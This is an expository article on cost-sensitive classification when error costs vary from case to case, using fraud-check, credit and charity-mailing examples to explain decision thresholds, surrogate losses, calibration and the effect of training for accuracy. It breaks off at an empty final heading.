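# Learning classifiers when the cost of a mistake depends on the case

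## Classifiers, error counts and cost tables

A classifier is a rule that takes a description of a case and returns a label, such as "fraud" or "legitimate". Machine learning builds such rules from past cases whose true labels are known. Engineers usually train and judge these rules by counting mistakes. Cost-sensitive classification instead looks for the rule whose mistakes cost least. A bank loses far more on a missed fraud of $3,000 than on one of $20, and holding up an honest customer has a different cost again. Costs that vary with the individual case, as well as with the true and chosen labels, are context-dependent, though many papers call them example-dependent or instance-dependent. Researchers disagree about when to take these costs into account. Cost-sensitive training includes them in the loss function or the training sample, while cost-agnostic training applies them only afterwards,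 to the model's predictions.

### Cases, labels and probabilities

The input x is all the information the classifier has about a case, and the true label y is +1 (positive, say fraud) or −1 (negative, legitimate). Training cases and future cases are independent draws from the data distribution, a fixed but unknown probability distribution over pairs (x, y).

The input seldom settles the label. Two payments can match in amount, hour, shop and country, and only one of them is fraud. The most anyone can get from x is therefore a probability,

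p(x) = P(y = +1 | x),

which is the share of frauds among all payments with input x. This number is a fact about the data, and a model can only estimate it.

The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and its average over the distribution is the error rate. Predicting +1 at x is wrong with probability 1 − p(x), and predicting −1 is wrong with probability p(x). The error rate is therefore lowest when a rule predicts the more probable label, which is +1 whenever p(x) exceeds one half. Even this ideal rule makes mistakes, and its error rate is the average over x of the smaller of p(x) and 1 − p(x).

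### Why learners minimise something else

A learner sees only a finite training set and chooses from a limited model class, such as all linear rules. The obvious plan is to pick the rule in the class with the fewest training mistakes, but Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) point out in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* that finding this rule is computationally intractable for many classes. They suspect this is because the 0-1 loss is a step function and so not convex.

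Suppose the inputs are lists of yes/no features, and a simple conjunction ("features 3 and 8 are both present") labels all but a tiny fraction of the examples correctly. Any such conjunction is also a linear rule, so a nearly perfect linear rule exists. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (2010) proves that finding a linear rule that gets even slightly more than half of the examples right is still NP-hard, which means that no efficient algorithm can do it on every data set unless P = NP. Either always answering "yes" or always answering "no" already gets at least half right. This is a worst-case result, and real data may be easier. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) mentions a simpler problem for methods that improve a model by following the slope of its loss. The slope of the 0-1 loss is zero wherever it exists, so it doesn't show these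 methods how to change the model.

For these reasons, most learning algorithms minimise a surrogate loss, a smoother or convex replacement for the loss they are really meant to reduce, as Zhong (2025) explains in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*. Two surrogates matter most here.

Hinge loss, used in support vector machines, is max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), where y is the true label (+1 or −1) and f(x) is a real-valued score whose sign gives the predicted label. The loss is zero when the score is on the correct side of zero by at least 1, and it increases linearly as the score moves from there toward the wrong side.

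Log loss applies to a predicted probability q that the label is positive. It equals −ln q when the label is positive and −ln(1 − q) when it is negative, so a prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 for a positive label and 2.30 for a negative one. In their standard forms, both losses are unit-cost losses, which depend on how far off the prediction was but not on what the mistake costs.

Log loss also has its lowest average when the model reports the true probability. If the true probability is p and the model reports q, the average log loss has slope (q − p) / (q(1 − q)) in q, which is negative below p and positive above it. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Composite Binary Losses*, define a proper loss as one whose average is lowest at the true probability. Squared error is proper too, but absolute error is not, since its average is lowest at q = 0 when p is 0.3.

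Hinge loss does not yield probabilities either. The best score under it is +1 whenever p(x) is above one half and −1 whenever it is below, so a payment with a 51% chance of fraud and one with a 99% chance get the same score. *Consistency and Finite Sample Behavior of Binary Class Probability Estimation* (2019) confirms that no transformation of the score recovers the probability. This doesn't matter for counting errors, because the decision depends only on whether p(x) is above one half. With unequal costs, the decision may depend on whether the chance of fraud is above 2%, and payments on both sides of that threshold can score −1. Whether minimizing a surrogate also minimizes the expected cost is the question of consistency, which has its own theory.

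Properness describes the minimum of the expected loss, and a trained model may be far from that minimum, so its probabilities need checking against outcomes. Calibrated probabilities match observed frequencies. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that assigns confidence 0.7 to ten cases and gets seven right. Lane reports that many studies have found classifiers overconfident, although some recent models are among the best calibrated.

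Calibration also doesn't guarantee that a model can tell cases apart. If 2 payments in 1,000 are frauds, a model that reports 0.002 for every payment is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the bank choose which ones to check. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) warns that calibrated probabilities may be too uniform to support decisions.

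### The payment example

Suppose a bank can either check each payment of amount A or let it through. A check costs $5 and, we assume, always stops a fraud. A fraud let through costs the bank A, and a legitimate payment let through costs nothing.

| | Fraud | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Check | $5 | $5 |
| Let through | A | $0 |

A table like this, which gives the cost of each chosen label under each true label, is called a cost matrix. Here "check" corresponds to the label "fraud". *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020) uses the same table, with an unspecified fixed cost in place of the $5.

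A correct decision can still have a cost in this table, since catching a fraud takes a $5 check. Treating every correct decision as free is a common accounting mistake, which Elkan (2001) examines in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. In the cost matrix for a well-known data set on German loan applicants, refusing a bad customer costs 0, refusing a good one costs 1 (the profit forgone), accepting a bad one costs 5 and accepting a good one costs 0. But refusing an applicant leaves the bank's assets unchanged whether the applicant is good or bad, so the two refusal entries should be equal.

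Elkan checks this by comparing two groups of four customers. One customer of each of the four types changes the bank's assets by a total of −4, while four good customers with loans change them by +4, a difference of 8. The published matrix gives total costs of 6 and 0, a difference of 6, because its entries don't all use the same baseline. The payment table passes this test because the bank spends the same $5 on a check regardless of the result.

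The table is still a simplification. The Fraud Detection Handbook's chapter *Cost-sensitive learning* also counts further fraud on the same card, the inconvenience to blocked customers and damage to the company's reputation. Elkan's own card example, which lists benefits instead of costs, assigns +$20 to refusing a fraud, −$20 to refusing an honest customer, and 2% of the amount to approving a legitimate purchase. The simple version keeps the feature that matters here, an entry that changes from one payment to the next.

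For a single payment with input x, the expected cost of letting it through is p(x)·A, and the expected cost of checking it is $5. If A is $1,000 and the chance of fraud is 3%, letting the payment through has an expected cost of $30, so the bank should check it even though it is 97% likely to be honest. The decision threshold is the probability of fraud above which checking costs less than letting the payment through, and it depends on A. When A is below $5, letting the payment through costs less even if it is certain to be fraudulent.

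The expected cost of a whole decision rule h is its average cost over the distribution, E[C(h(x), y, x)]. Here h(x) is the rule's choice for input x, and C(a, y, x) is the cost of choosing a when the true label is y and the input is x. The rule's regret is its expected cost minus that of the best possible rule.

The number of mistakes a classifier makes can be a poor guide to their cost. Suppose that 1,000 payments include two frauds, one of $20 and one of $3,000, and that checking a payment costs $5. A bank that lets everything through makes two mistakes and loses $3,020. A bank that checks ten payments and catches only the $3,000 fraud makes ten mistakes (nine needless checks and one miss) but loses only $70, which is $50 for the checks plus the $20 fraud. If the ten checks catch only the $20 fraud instead, the error counts are the same, but the loss is $3,050. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation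 for Binary Classifiers* (2025) makes the general point that when costs vary by example, the total depends on which cases the classifier got wrong, not just how many.

### From unit costs to context-dependent costs

Cost matrices have three levels of generality. With unit costs, every mistake costs 1 and every correct answer 0, so expected cost is the error rate. With class-dependent costs, the entries can differ but stay the same for every case. If the bank replaced A with the average fraud, say $200, it would treat a missed $10 fraud and a missed $4,000 fraud as equally bad. With context-dependent costs, each case has its own matrix. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (2021) calls these three levels uniform, class-dependent and instance-dependent.

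Each level contains the one before it as a special case. Jan, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Soft Methodology for Cost-and-error Sensitive Classification*, formalise this for any number of labels by giving each case a cost vector, with one entry for every label the classifier might choose. If the vector depends only on the true label, the costs are class-dependent. If it also has 0 for the true label and 1 everywhere else, minimising expected cost is ordinary classification.

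Their convention sets the cost of a correct label to zero. For payments above $5, subtracting $5 from both entries in the fraud column makes the payment table fit this convention. This lowers every rule's total cost by the same amount, so the ranking of rules does not change. A missed fraud then costs A − 5 dollars, and a needless check costs $5.

*Input dependent misclassification costs for cost-sensitive classifiers* (Hollmén, Skubacz and Taniguchi, 2000) is an early paper stating that costs may depend on the input. It replaces the fixed numbers in the cost matrix with functions of the input, calculated for each case, and tests the idea on telephone fraud. The data covered 304 fraudulent and 1,988 legitimate subscribers over seven weeks. A missed fraud cost the operator the price of that day's calls, and a false alarm cost a small fixed sum plus a small fraction of the customer's business.

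They used the same estimated probabilities to make decisions with equal, fixed and input-dependent costs, and compared the operator's profit. The input-dependent version did well even when the assumed fraud rate was far from the true one, though it had an advantage because they scored it with the same cost figures it used to make decisions. On simulated data, with an accurate model and nearly the right fraud rate, the equal-cost version did best. Theory would not predict this, and the paper does not really explain it.

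Turney, in *Types of Cost in Inductive Concept Learning*, credits Fawcett and Provost's work of 1996 and 1997 with the observation that the cost of missing a fraud depends on the money involved. Turney also considers keeping a fixed cost matrix by splitting the classes, so that "sick" becomes "sick and young" and "sick and elderly", each with its own costs. This works if costs take only a few values, but payment amounts vary continuously and would require too many classes.

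Context-dependent costs need not be monetary. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, derive them from disagreement among people who label online comments as toxic or not. Either label is defensible when the annotators split six to four, but a classifier that contradicts a unanimous vote of ten is clearly wrong. The cost of a mistake is the absolute value of the logarithm of (yes votes + 1)/(no votes + 1), which makes the unanimous case about seven times as costly as the split one.

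They then divide the cost of a classifier's mistakes by the cost of getting everything wrong, a ratio that equals the error rate when all costs are the same. One simple classifier mislabelled 5.3% of the comments but incurred only 1.8% of the possible cost, because its mistakes fell mostly on comments that had divided the annotators. (Kang and Mussmann call this a normalised regret. Their benchmark is the best choice for each example in hindsight, which is a stricter standard than the best rule that sees only x.)

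### Three things that are easily confused with it

Class imbalance means that one label is much rarer than the other. *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning* (2026) describes it only by the two class proportions, without reference to costs. Under heavy imbalance, even the best rule for the 0-1 loss will miss many of the rare cases, because the common label is usually more likely to be correct.

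People confuse class imbalance with unequal costs because they often treat imbalance by pretending that mistakes on the rare class cost more. *A Comprehensive Survey on Imbalanced Data Learning* (2025) lists cost-sensitive learning among the remedies for imbalance. Hollmén and colleagues had already objected that this practice equates rare cases with expensive ones and ignores the real costs. Frauds could make up half of all payments and still range from $20 to $3,000, and a rare label may cost no more to miss than a common one.

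The cost of acquiring features is the cost of gathering information before deciding, such as the price of a blood test. Turney treats such test costs as a separate category from the cost of errors. The two interact, because judging whether a test is worth buying requires knowing what a wrong diagnosis would cost. The bank's $5 check is one of the two final decisions in the example rather than a test of this sort, since its result never goes back into the classifier as an input.

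Finally, "context" can refer to inputs whose meaning depends on their surroundings. A $900 purchase at three in the morning is routine for a customer who works nights but suspicious for one who never has. The two purchases differ in p(x), but the bank would lose $900 on either if it were fraudulent. The classifier can account for this difference if x includes the customer's history.

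## The best decision when costs differ from case to case

Checking a payment whenever its expected fraud loss exceeds $5 is an example of choosing the decision with the highest expected value. A decision's expected value is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by the probability of each label. This rule is harder to apply when a model has to estimate the costs as well as the probabilities.

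### The threshold and the stake

*Predicting Binary Outcomes*, by the economists Elliott and Lieli (2010), starts from a utility function U(a, y, x), the value to the decision maker of taking action a when the true label is y and the input is x. Utility is cost with the sign reversed. Both a and y can be +1 or −1, so each input has four utilities. The input helps predict the label and also changes what the outcomes are worth. One of the paper's examples is the import of foreign plants, where the traits that help predict whether a species will become invasive are often related to the damage it would do.

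They assume that the right action always has higher utility than the wrong one. Two gains are then positive for every x:

G₊(x) = U(+1, +1, x) − U(−1, +1, x)

G₋(x) = U(−1, −1, x) − U(+1, −1, x)

G₊ is the gain from acting correctly when the label is positive, and G₋ is the gain from acting correctly when it is negative. The expected utility of action +1 is p(x)·U(+1, +1, x) + (1 − p(x))·U(+1, −1, x), and the expression for action −1 has the same form. Subtracting the second from the first leaves

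p(x)·G₊(x) − (1 − p(x))·G₋(x).

Now let b(x) = G₊(x) + G₋(x) and c(x) = G₋(x)/b(x). The difference becomes

b(x)·(p(x) − c(x)).

Since b(x) is positive, action +1 is better exactly when p(x) is above c(x), so c(x) is the decision threshold. It lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when a false alarm costs more relative to a miss. Choosing the worse action at x raises the expected cost by b(x) times the distance between p(x) and c(x). A rule's regret is the average of this increase over all cases, counting zero where the rule chooses the better action.

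The derivation also assumes that the action does not affect the label. Checking a payment does not make it fraudulent, but a school that flags a pupil as a likely dropout might make the pupil more likely to drop out. A single p(x) would not be enough in that case, because the probability would depend on the action.

In the payment example, G₊ is A − 5 and G₋ is 5. The stake is therefore A, the amount of the payment, and the threshold is 5/A. At a 3% risk of fraud the decisions are:

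| Amount | Threshold | Expected fraud loss at 3% | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 25% | $0.60 | Let through |
| $100 | 5% | $3 | Let through |
| $1,000 | 0.5% | $30 | Check |
| $3,000 | 0.17% | $90 | Check |

The decision changes at about $167. A $20 payment with a 20% chance of fraud should go through, while a $1,000 payment with a 1% chance needs a check. Neither a single probability threshold nor a ranking of payments by probability of fraud could reproduce these choices.

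The best cutoff for approving a loan also depends on the terms of the loan. Lieli and White, in *The Construction of Empirical Credit Scoring Rules Based on Maximization Principles*, consider a lender who can approve an application or put the money into government bonds. The lender should approve when the probability of repayment exceeds 1/(1 + gain/loss), where the gain is the profit on a repaid loan and the loss is what a default would cost. A loan that would earn $200 or lose $800 needs a repayment probability above 80%, and one that would earn $50 or lose $950 needs one above 95%. Lenders customarily apply one cutoff to everyone, often chosen by a rule of thumb, which is not optimal when loan terms differ. The formula can also include aims other than profit. In a special loan programme, for example, including a value for lending to a disadvantaged group lowers the threshold for that group's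 members.

The rule depends only on whether the probability is above or below the threshold. For a $1,000 payment, estimates of 1% and 40% both lead to a check, so a model can be badly wrong about p(x) and still make every decision correctly. Elliott and Lieli therefore call full knowledge of p(x) sufficient but not necessary, and they propose estimating the right decisions directly. Small errors can still lead to wrong decisions. If the true risk on that $1,000 payment is 0.8% and the model estimates 0.3%, the bank wrongly lets it through.

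### The same problem as a weighted error count

The expected utility of a rule h can also be written as a count of mistakes in which some mistakes weigh more than others. On each case the rule earns U(y, y, x), the utility of the right action, minus a penalty if it is wrong. The penalty is G₊(x) for missing a positive and G₋(x) for a false alarm. U(y, y, x) is the same whatever the rule does, so maximising expected utility amounts to minimising

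E[w(x, y)·1{h(x) ≠ y}],

where 1{h(x) ≠ y} is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The weight w(x, y) is b(x)·(1 − c(x)) for a positive case and b(x)·c(x) for a negative one, which are G₊ and G₋ again. The stake is the sum of the two weights, and the threshold determines how it divides between them. A $1,000 payment has a weight of 995 if it is fraudulent and 5 if it is legitimate. For a $20 payment the weights are 15 and 5.

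Elliott and Lieli maximise the average of b(x)·[y + 1 − 2c(x)]·sign(g(x)), where g is a score whose sign gives the action. *Model Selection in Utility-Maximizing Binary Prediction* (Su, 2020) shows that this is cost-sensitive classification with a separate misclassification cost for each observation. (Su's weights are twice the ones above, which doesn't change the solution.) If the stake b(x) is constant and the threshold c(x) is one half, all the weights are equal and the objective reduces to the error rate. *Nonparametric Uniform Inference in Binary Classification and Policy Values* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also puts the problem of deciding who should receive a treatment into this form.

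### Which features of a cost matrix matter

Elkan works with cost matrices instead of utilities. If C(a, y) is the cost of choosing a when the true label is y, the threshold is

[C(+1, −1) − C(−1, −1)] / [C(+1, −1) − C(−1, −1) + C(−1, +1) − C(+1, +1)].

This is c(x) with costs in place of utilities. Elkan notes that two changes to a matrix never affect the best decision: multiplying every entry by the same positive number, which changes the unit (such as from dollars to cents), and adding the same number to every entry, which moves the baseline.

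Together these changes can turn any reasonable two-label matrix into one where a correct negative costs 0 and a false alarm costs 1. The costs of a miss and a correct positive can still vary, but the threshold depends only on the difference between them. In the payment example, dividing the matrix by 5 gives a missed fraud a cost of A/5 and a caught one a cost of 1. The threshold is 1/(1 + A/5 − 1), or 5/A as before.

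To compare two imperfect rules, the bank must express all the cost matrices in the same unit. Suppose it instead divides each payment's matrix by the amount of that payment. The best decision for each payment stays the same, because only the unit of its matrix has changed, so this does no harm if the bank makes every decision perfectly. But every payment now has a stake of 1, and missing a $3,000 fraud counts only a third more than missing a $20 one (0.998 against 0.75).

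Elkan calls a cost matrix reasonable if, for each true label, predicting the wrong label costs more than predicting the right one. Elliott and Lieli make the same assumption about utilities. If the condition fails for one true label only, the same choice is best for every case with that matrix, however probable each label is. This happens with payments below $5, so the bank can remove them from the problem. In larger matrices, a choice that costs at least as much as some other choice under every true label is never needed.

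The threshold also depends on what the matrix includes. With the benefits listed in Elkan's card example, refusing a purchase of x dollars is best when the probability of fraud exceeds (20 + 0.02x)/(40 + 1.02x). This threshold is about 34% for a $20 purchase and 3.8% for a $1,000 one, so a $1,000 purchase with a 3% probability of fraud would now be approved. The threshold never falls below about 2%, however large the purchase, because refusing an honest customer costs more as the amount rises.

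### More than two labels

With more than two labels a single threshold no longer settles the matter, but the principle is the same. The best choice is the a that minimises

Σⱼ P(y = j | x)·C(a, j, x),

the average cost of a over the possible true labels j.

Suppose a payment has a 90% chance of being legitimate, a 6% chance of coming from a stolen card and a 4% chance of coming from a hijacked account. Doing nothing costs $0, $500 and $2,000 in these three situations. Replacing the card costs $10 in the first two, but it doesn't stop a hijacker, so the loss in the third is still $2,000. Freezing the account costs $40 in every case. The expected costs are $110 for doing nothing, $89.60 for replacing the card and $40 for freezing the account. The bank should freeze the account, as it would if it knew the account had been hijacked, although hijacking is the least likely of the three possibilities.

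### When the cost is unknown too

A bank knows the amount of a payment when it decides whether to check it, but a charity deciding whom to write to does not know what each person would give. Similarly, a bank that authorises a hotel guest's card at check-in does not know the final bill. Bianca Zadrozny and Charles Elkan address this situation in *Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities are Both Unknown* (2001), where a learner has to estimate both the costs and the probabilities for each new case.

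It is tempting to estimate them separately and multiply. Suppose guests of a certain kind have a 2% risk of fraud and an average bill of $100. The product is $2, which does not justify a $5 check. But people using stolen cards may spend more freely. If the fraudulent bills average $400, the expected loss is 2% of $400, or $8, and the check pays. The correct expected loss is

p(x)·E[A | x, y = +1],

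where the average amount covers only the frauds among cases with input x. The simple product leaves out the covariance between the amount and the label, which is $6 in this example.

The data that Zadrozny and Elkan used show the opposite relationship. They come from a 1997 mailing by the Paralyzed Veterans of America, an American charity, and were the test problem in a contest at the 1998 KDD data mining conference. Each letter cost $0.68, and about 5% of recipients donated. Wang, Zhou and colleagues report in *Mining Customer Value* that people who were more likely to give tended to give less, so ranking by probability alone moves the most valuable donors down the list.

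The charity should write to a person when the probability of a gift exceeds 0.68/v(x), where v(x) is the estimated gift if that person gives. It should not write to someone with a 10% chance of giving $5, because the expected gift of $0.50 is less than the $0.68 cost of a letter, but it should write to someone with a 2% chance of giving $50, whose expected gift is $1. A class-dependent version would use one average gift, and therefore one threshold, for everyone. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives figures for the same data that imply an average gift of $15.13 and a threshold of 4.5%.

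The gift model learns only from donors, about one person in twenty, because only they have a gift on record, but the charity then applies it to everybody. Econometricians call the resulting error sample selection bias. The economist James Heckman first studied it in work on labour supply, where wages are on record only for people who have a job. *Learning From Labeled And Unlabeled Data* (2011) describes Heckman's model as a pair of equations: a probit equation gives the chance that a case has a recorded outcome, and a linear regression gives the outcome. Bias arises only if the random parts of the two equations are correlated. The usual remedy is to fit the probit first and add a term computed from it to the regression as an extra input. Zadrozny and Elkan base their correction on this work.

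The mailing rule needs only the average gift among people with input x who would give, and a sufficiently flexible model could learn this from past donors alone. The correction is needed because a linear regression on a few features is less flexible. It fits best among people who are likely to give, and they tend to give little. The extra term lets the estimated gift vary with the chance of giving.

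### Why the probabilities must be calibrated

When the threshold is the same for every case, a model's scores can be badly scaled as long as they rank cases correctly, because the user can try different cutoffs and keep the one that works best. Elkan recommends this for naive Bayes, a simple method that treats the features as independent within each class and usually gives scores too close to 0 or 1. Trying cutoffs doesn't work when every case has its own threshold, because a threshold of 0.68/v(x) is correct only if the scores are true probabilities.

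*Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers*, a companion paper by Zadrozny and Elkan, compares ways of putting scores on that scale. A decision tree uses a series of questions to sort cases into groups, called leaves. It usually scores a case by the share of positives among the training cases in its leaf. These shares are unreliable in small leaves, and they are too extreme because the algorithm chooses questions that separate the classes. The standard remedy is to prune the tree for accuracy, but on the donation data this left a single leaf that labelled everyone a non-donor. That tree was 95% accurate, but the charity would have sent no letters and raised no money.

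Zadrozny and Elkan keep the full tree and adjust its scores. In a leaf with k donors among n cases, smoothing replaces the score k/n with (k + r·m)/(n + m), where r is the overall share of donors and m, which they set to 200, controls the strength of the adjustment. A leaf with three donors among ten people then gets a score of about 6% instead of 30%. Their other method, curtailment, uses the share of donors in the last group with at least 200 training cases on the way down the tree.

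For naive Bayes, they use binning. They sort the training cases by score, divide them into ten bins of equal size, and estimate each new case's probability of donating as the share of donors in its bin.

They compared these methods by the profit the mailing rule earned on 96,367 people outside the training data, using the same gift estimates each time. Writing to everyone would have earned $10,560. The rule earned $9,531 with raw naive Bayes scores and $14,642 with binned ones. Binning gives some neighbouring scores the same value but otherwise keeps their order, so almost all of that gain came from the change of scale. Profit rose by more than half, although the mean squared error of the probabilities fell by only about 6%.

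The unpruned tree earned $10,538 with raw scores and $14,741 with both smoothing and curtailment, about the same as the contest winner's $14,712. Giving everyone the same 5% probability, so that people differed only in their estimated gifts, earned $12,252. On these data, a good estimate of the cost with no information about the label earned more than the raw tree's probabilities.

### Results with estimated gifts

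The paper on unknown costs compares two ways of using the estimates. The direct method puts the estimated probability and gift into the mailing rule. MetaCost, an earlier method by Pedro Domingos, uses estimated probabilities to give each training case its cheapest label and then trains an ordinary classifier on the new labels. Zadrozny and Elkan adapted it to costs that vary by person. Wang and colleagues reproduce the profits:

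| Source of the probabilities | MetaCost | Direct method |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed tree | $12,835 | $14,321 |
| Curtailed tree | $11,283 | $14,161 |
| Binned naive Bayes | $14,113 | $15,094 |
| Average of the two trees | $13,284 | $14,879 |
| Average of all three | $13,515 | $15,329 |

The direct method earned more in every row. According to Zadrozny and Elkan's analysis, a difference must reach $1,090 to be statistically significant, and four of the five differences do. The exception is binned naive Bayes, at $981. The best direct result beat the contest winner by $617, which is also too little to be statistically significant.

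The benefit of the selection correction is harder to see. In the companion paper, with gifts estimated by a simple linear regression, the smoothed tree, the curtailed tree and binned naive Bayes earned $13,897, $14,190 and $14,642. Two of the three direct results are a little over $400 higher than their counterparts there, and the third is slightly lower. Even if the correction accounts for the whole difference, an effect this small could easily be due to chance.

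Wang and colleagues object that this approach ignores the size of gifts while learning the probabilities, so it may overlook the rare people who give a lot. Their method estimates the profit from each person without first estimating a probability. It looks for combinations of features that are common among donors and chooses among them by the profit they brought in. On the same test data, it earned $20,693 with 23,437 letters, while the contest winner used 56,330. That is a large gain, but Wang and colleagues drew on a file of 479 variables, whereas Zadrozny and Elkan's calibration study used seven. We therefore can't tell how much of the gain came from considering gifts earlier and how much from having more information about each person.

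## How training for accuracy goes wrong, and when it does not

Training without costs can work. On the donation data, the direct method did well even though it ignored the size of the gifts when estimating the probabilities. Problems come from particular ways of using unit-cost losses, and some of these are easy to avoid.

### Choosing a model by its error rate

Suppose ten of 10,000 payments are frauds of $2,000 each, and checking a payment costs $5. Model A lets every payment through. It makes ten mistakes, an error rate of 0.1%, and the bank loses $20,000. Model B flags 210 payments for checking, including all ten frauds. Its 200 false alarms give it an error rate of 2%, but the bank pays only $1,050 for the checks. Choosing the model with fewer mistakes would cost the bank about nineteen times as much.

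Catching one of these frauds saves $1,995, which would pay for 399 needless checks. Model B would remain cheaper until it raised 3,990 false alarms, an error rate of about 40%.

Researchers often compare models by accuracy. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to survey the evaluation measures in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, the machine learning conference ICML and the fairness conference FAccT, where more than half of the papers used it. Flores and colleagues add that practitioners often train with log loss but then select the final model using a measure with a fixed threshold. A bank that does this may reject a good model it has already trained.

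### Hinge loss and log loss

Some losses do their damage earlier, because they remove the information that a later threshold would need. Let p be the true chance of fraud for some input and f the model's score. For scores between −1 and +1, the average hinge loss is

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 + f) = 1 + (1 − 2p)f.

This is a straight line in f with slope 1 − 2p. When p is below one half, the slope is positive, so the loss falls as the score decreases to −1. Below −1, the legitimate payments have zero loss, and a lower score only increases the loss on the frauds. So the best score is −1 for every p below one half and, by the same argument, +1 for every p above it.

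Log loss is proper, so the best report is p itself. For payments of $1,000, where the threshold is 0.5%, the two losses compare as follows:

| True risk | Best score under hinge loss | Best report under log loss | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −1 | 0.1% | Let through |
| 3% | −1 | 3% | Check |
| 60% | +1 | 60% | Check |

If the bank receives one payment from each of the first two rows, the log-loss reports lead it to let the first through and check the second, at an expected cost of $1 + $5 = $6. The hinge scores for the two payments are identical, so the bank has to treat them alike wherever it sets the cutoff. Checking both costs $10, and letting both through has an expected cost of $31.

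Log loss keeps this information because it adds up the costs of decisions at every possible threshold, an older result that Flores and colleagues restate. In this result, a missed fraud at threshold c costs 1 − c and a false alarm costs c. A model that gives a fraud the probability q misses it at every threshold above q. If each threshold has weight 1/(c(1 − c)), the total cost is the integral of 1/c from q to 1, which equals −ln q, the log loss for a positive case. The weights are largest near 0 and 1, so the low thresholds that matter to the bank count heavily. The error rate reflects only decisions at a threshold of one half.

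The result for hinge loss describes a perfectly trained model, but real support vector machines approach it. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Comment on "Support Vector Machines with Applications"*, point out that, under reasonable conditions, the scores of a sufficiently flexible machine converge to −1 and +1 as the data grow. In exchange for the lost probabilities, a trained support vector machine typically depends on a small share of its training cases, which simplifies computation. This sparseness seems to be incompatible with estimating probabilities.

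Another *Comment on "Support Vector Machines with Applications"* (Wahba, 2006) gives an example with 300 evenly spaced points whose labels were drawn at random from a known probability curve. The support vector machine's score stayed near −1 on one side of the boundary and near +1 on the other, while a model fitted with log loss and a penalty on roughness followed the true curve. Both put the boundary in almost the same place, so they would have had similar error rates. Wahba warns against reading a probability off the support vector machine's score, which is tempting because this score mostly stays between −1 and +1.

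Tuning the cutoff afterwards does not repair the problem. In *Surrogate regret bounds for generalized classification performance metrics* (2015), Kotłowski and Dembczyński set up a task with 25 possible inputs, each with a randomly chosen probability of being positive. They trained models with log loss and with hinge loss on up to 10,000 examples, then used separate data to find the cutoff with the best F-measure, a score that balances missed positives against false alarms. The best cutoff for this measure is usually not one half. With log loss, the gap to the best possible F-measure shrank to zero as the data grew, but with hinge loss it did not.

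Linear support vector machines did better than this would suggest. When Kotłowski and Dembczyński repeated the test with two continuous inputs and linear rules, the tuned machine came quite close to the best F-measure. A linear score cannot jump from −1 to +1, so it often rose and fell with the probability. This is not reliable, because when one label was much rarer, the machine sometimes gave every case the same score. On two real data sets, linear models trained with hinge loss and log loss gave nearly the same results. The theoretical objection to hinge loss is therefore strongest for flexible models with plenty of data, which is also where log loss works best.

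### The default cutoff

A model can estimate every probability correctly and still lead to bad decisions if the software uses a 50% cutoff to turn those probabilities into labels. With that cutoff, the software approves 100 payments of $1,000 that each have a 3% risk of fraud, for an expected loss of $3,000, even though checking them all would cost only $500.

scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a tutorial for a software library whose classifiers use 50% by default, measures the effect on the German credit data. It uses the published matrix, in which accepting a bad customer costs 5 and refusing a good one costs 1. At the default cutoff the model's decisions on the test applicants cost 209. The tutorial holds out a quarter of the 1,000 applicants for testing, about 175 of them good customers, so refusing everyone would have cost only 175. A cutoff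 chosen on the training data to minimise cost brought the total down to 143.

That cutoff was 3%, although the matrix implies a threshold of 1/6, or about 17%, for calibrated probabilities. One likely reason is that the model's probabilities were too extreme, so many applicants with a substantial risk got estimates of a few per cent. Chance may also have contributed, because the training data contain only about 225 bad customers.

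The tutorial's other example, in which costs depend on the amount, covers 284,807 card payments, 492 of them fraudulent. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraud loses all of it. Refusing a legitimate payment loses €5, and refusing a fraud earns €50. On the test half of the data, approving everything earned €221,445. A logistic regression, which is a linear model trained with log loss, earned €244,920 with the default cutoff and €249,433 with a tuned cutoff of 3%. Tuning the cutoff increased the model's gain over approving everything by about a fifth. The exact figure is uncertain because the test half contained only about 246 frauds.

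The tutorial still applies one cutoff to every payment. With these costs, refusing a payment of A euros is best when the probability of fraud exceeds (5 + 0.02A)/(55 + 1.02A). This threshold is about 7% for a €20 payment and 2.3% for a €1,000 one, and it always stays between about 2% and 9%. A cutoff of 50% is therefore too high for every payment, while 3% is close to the right threshold for larger ones. Using each payment's own threshold might help less here than in the $5 example, where thresholds range from a fraction of a per cent to 100%.

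### What an error rate guarantees

Suppose a developer can promise that a model's error rate will not exceed e. If no mistake costs more than M, mistakes will cost at most e × M per case on average. For Model A, e is 0.1% and M is $1,995, so the limit is just under $2 a payment, or $19,950 for 10,000 payments. Model A's mistakes cost exactly that much. (Perfect labelling would have cost $50, for ten checks.)

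To be sure of losing no more than ten cents a payment, the bank would need an error rate of about 0.005%, or one mistake in 20,000. This assumes that every mistake is of the most expensive kind, and most models would do better than that. In Kang and Mussmann's toxic-comment data, the mistakes fell mostly on cases where a mistake mattered little. But the bank can't tell from the error rate alone whether the same is true of its own model.

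If payments have no upper limit, a low error rate puts no limit on the cost. Missing one fraudulent $10 million transfer among a million payments gives an error rate of only 0.0001% but costs an average of $10 per payment, twice as much as checking every payment. Theorems about context-dependent costs often exclude such cases by assumption. For example, *Binary Choice with Asymmetric Loss in a Data-Rich Environment* (Babii, Chen and colleagues, 2020) proves its guarantees for costs that vary with the input but stay below a fixed limit.

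### When some model makes no mistakes

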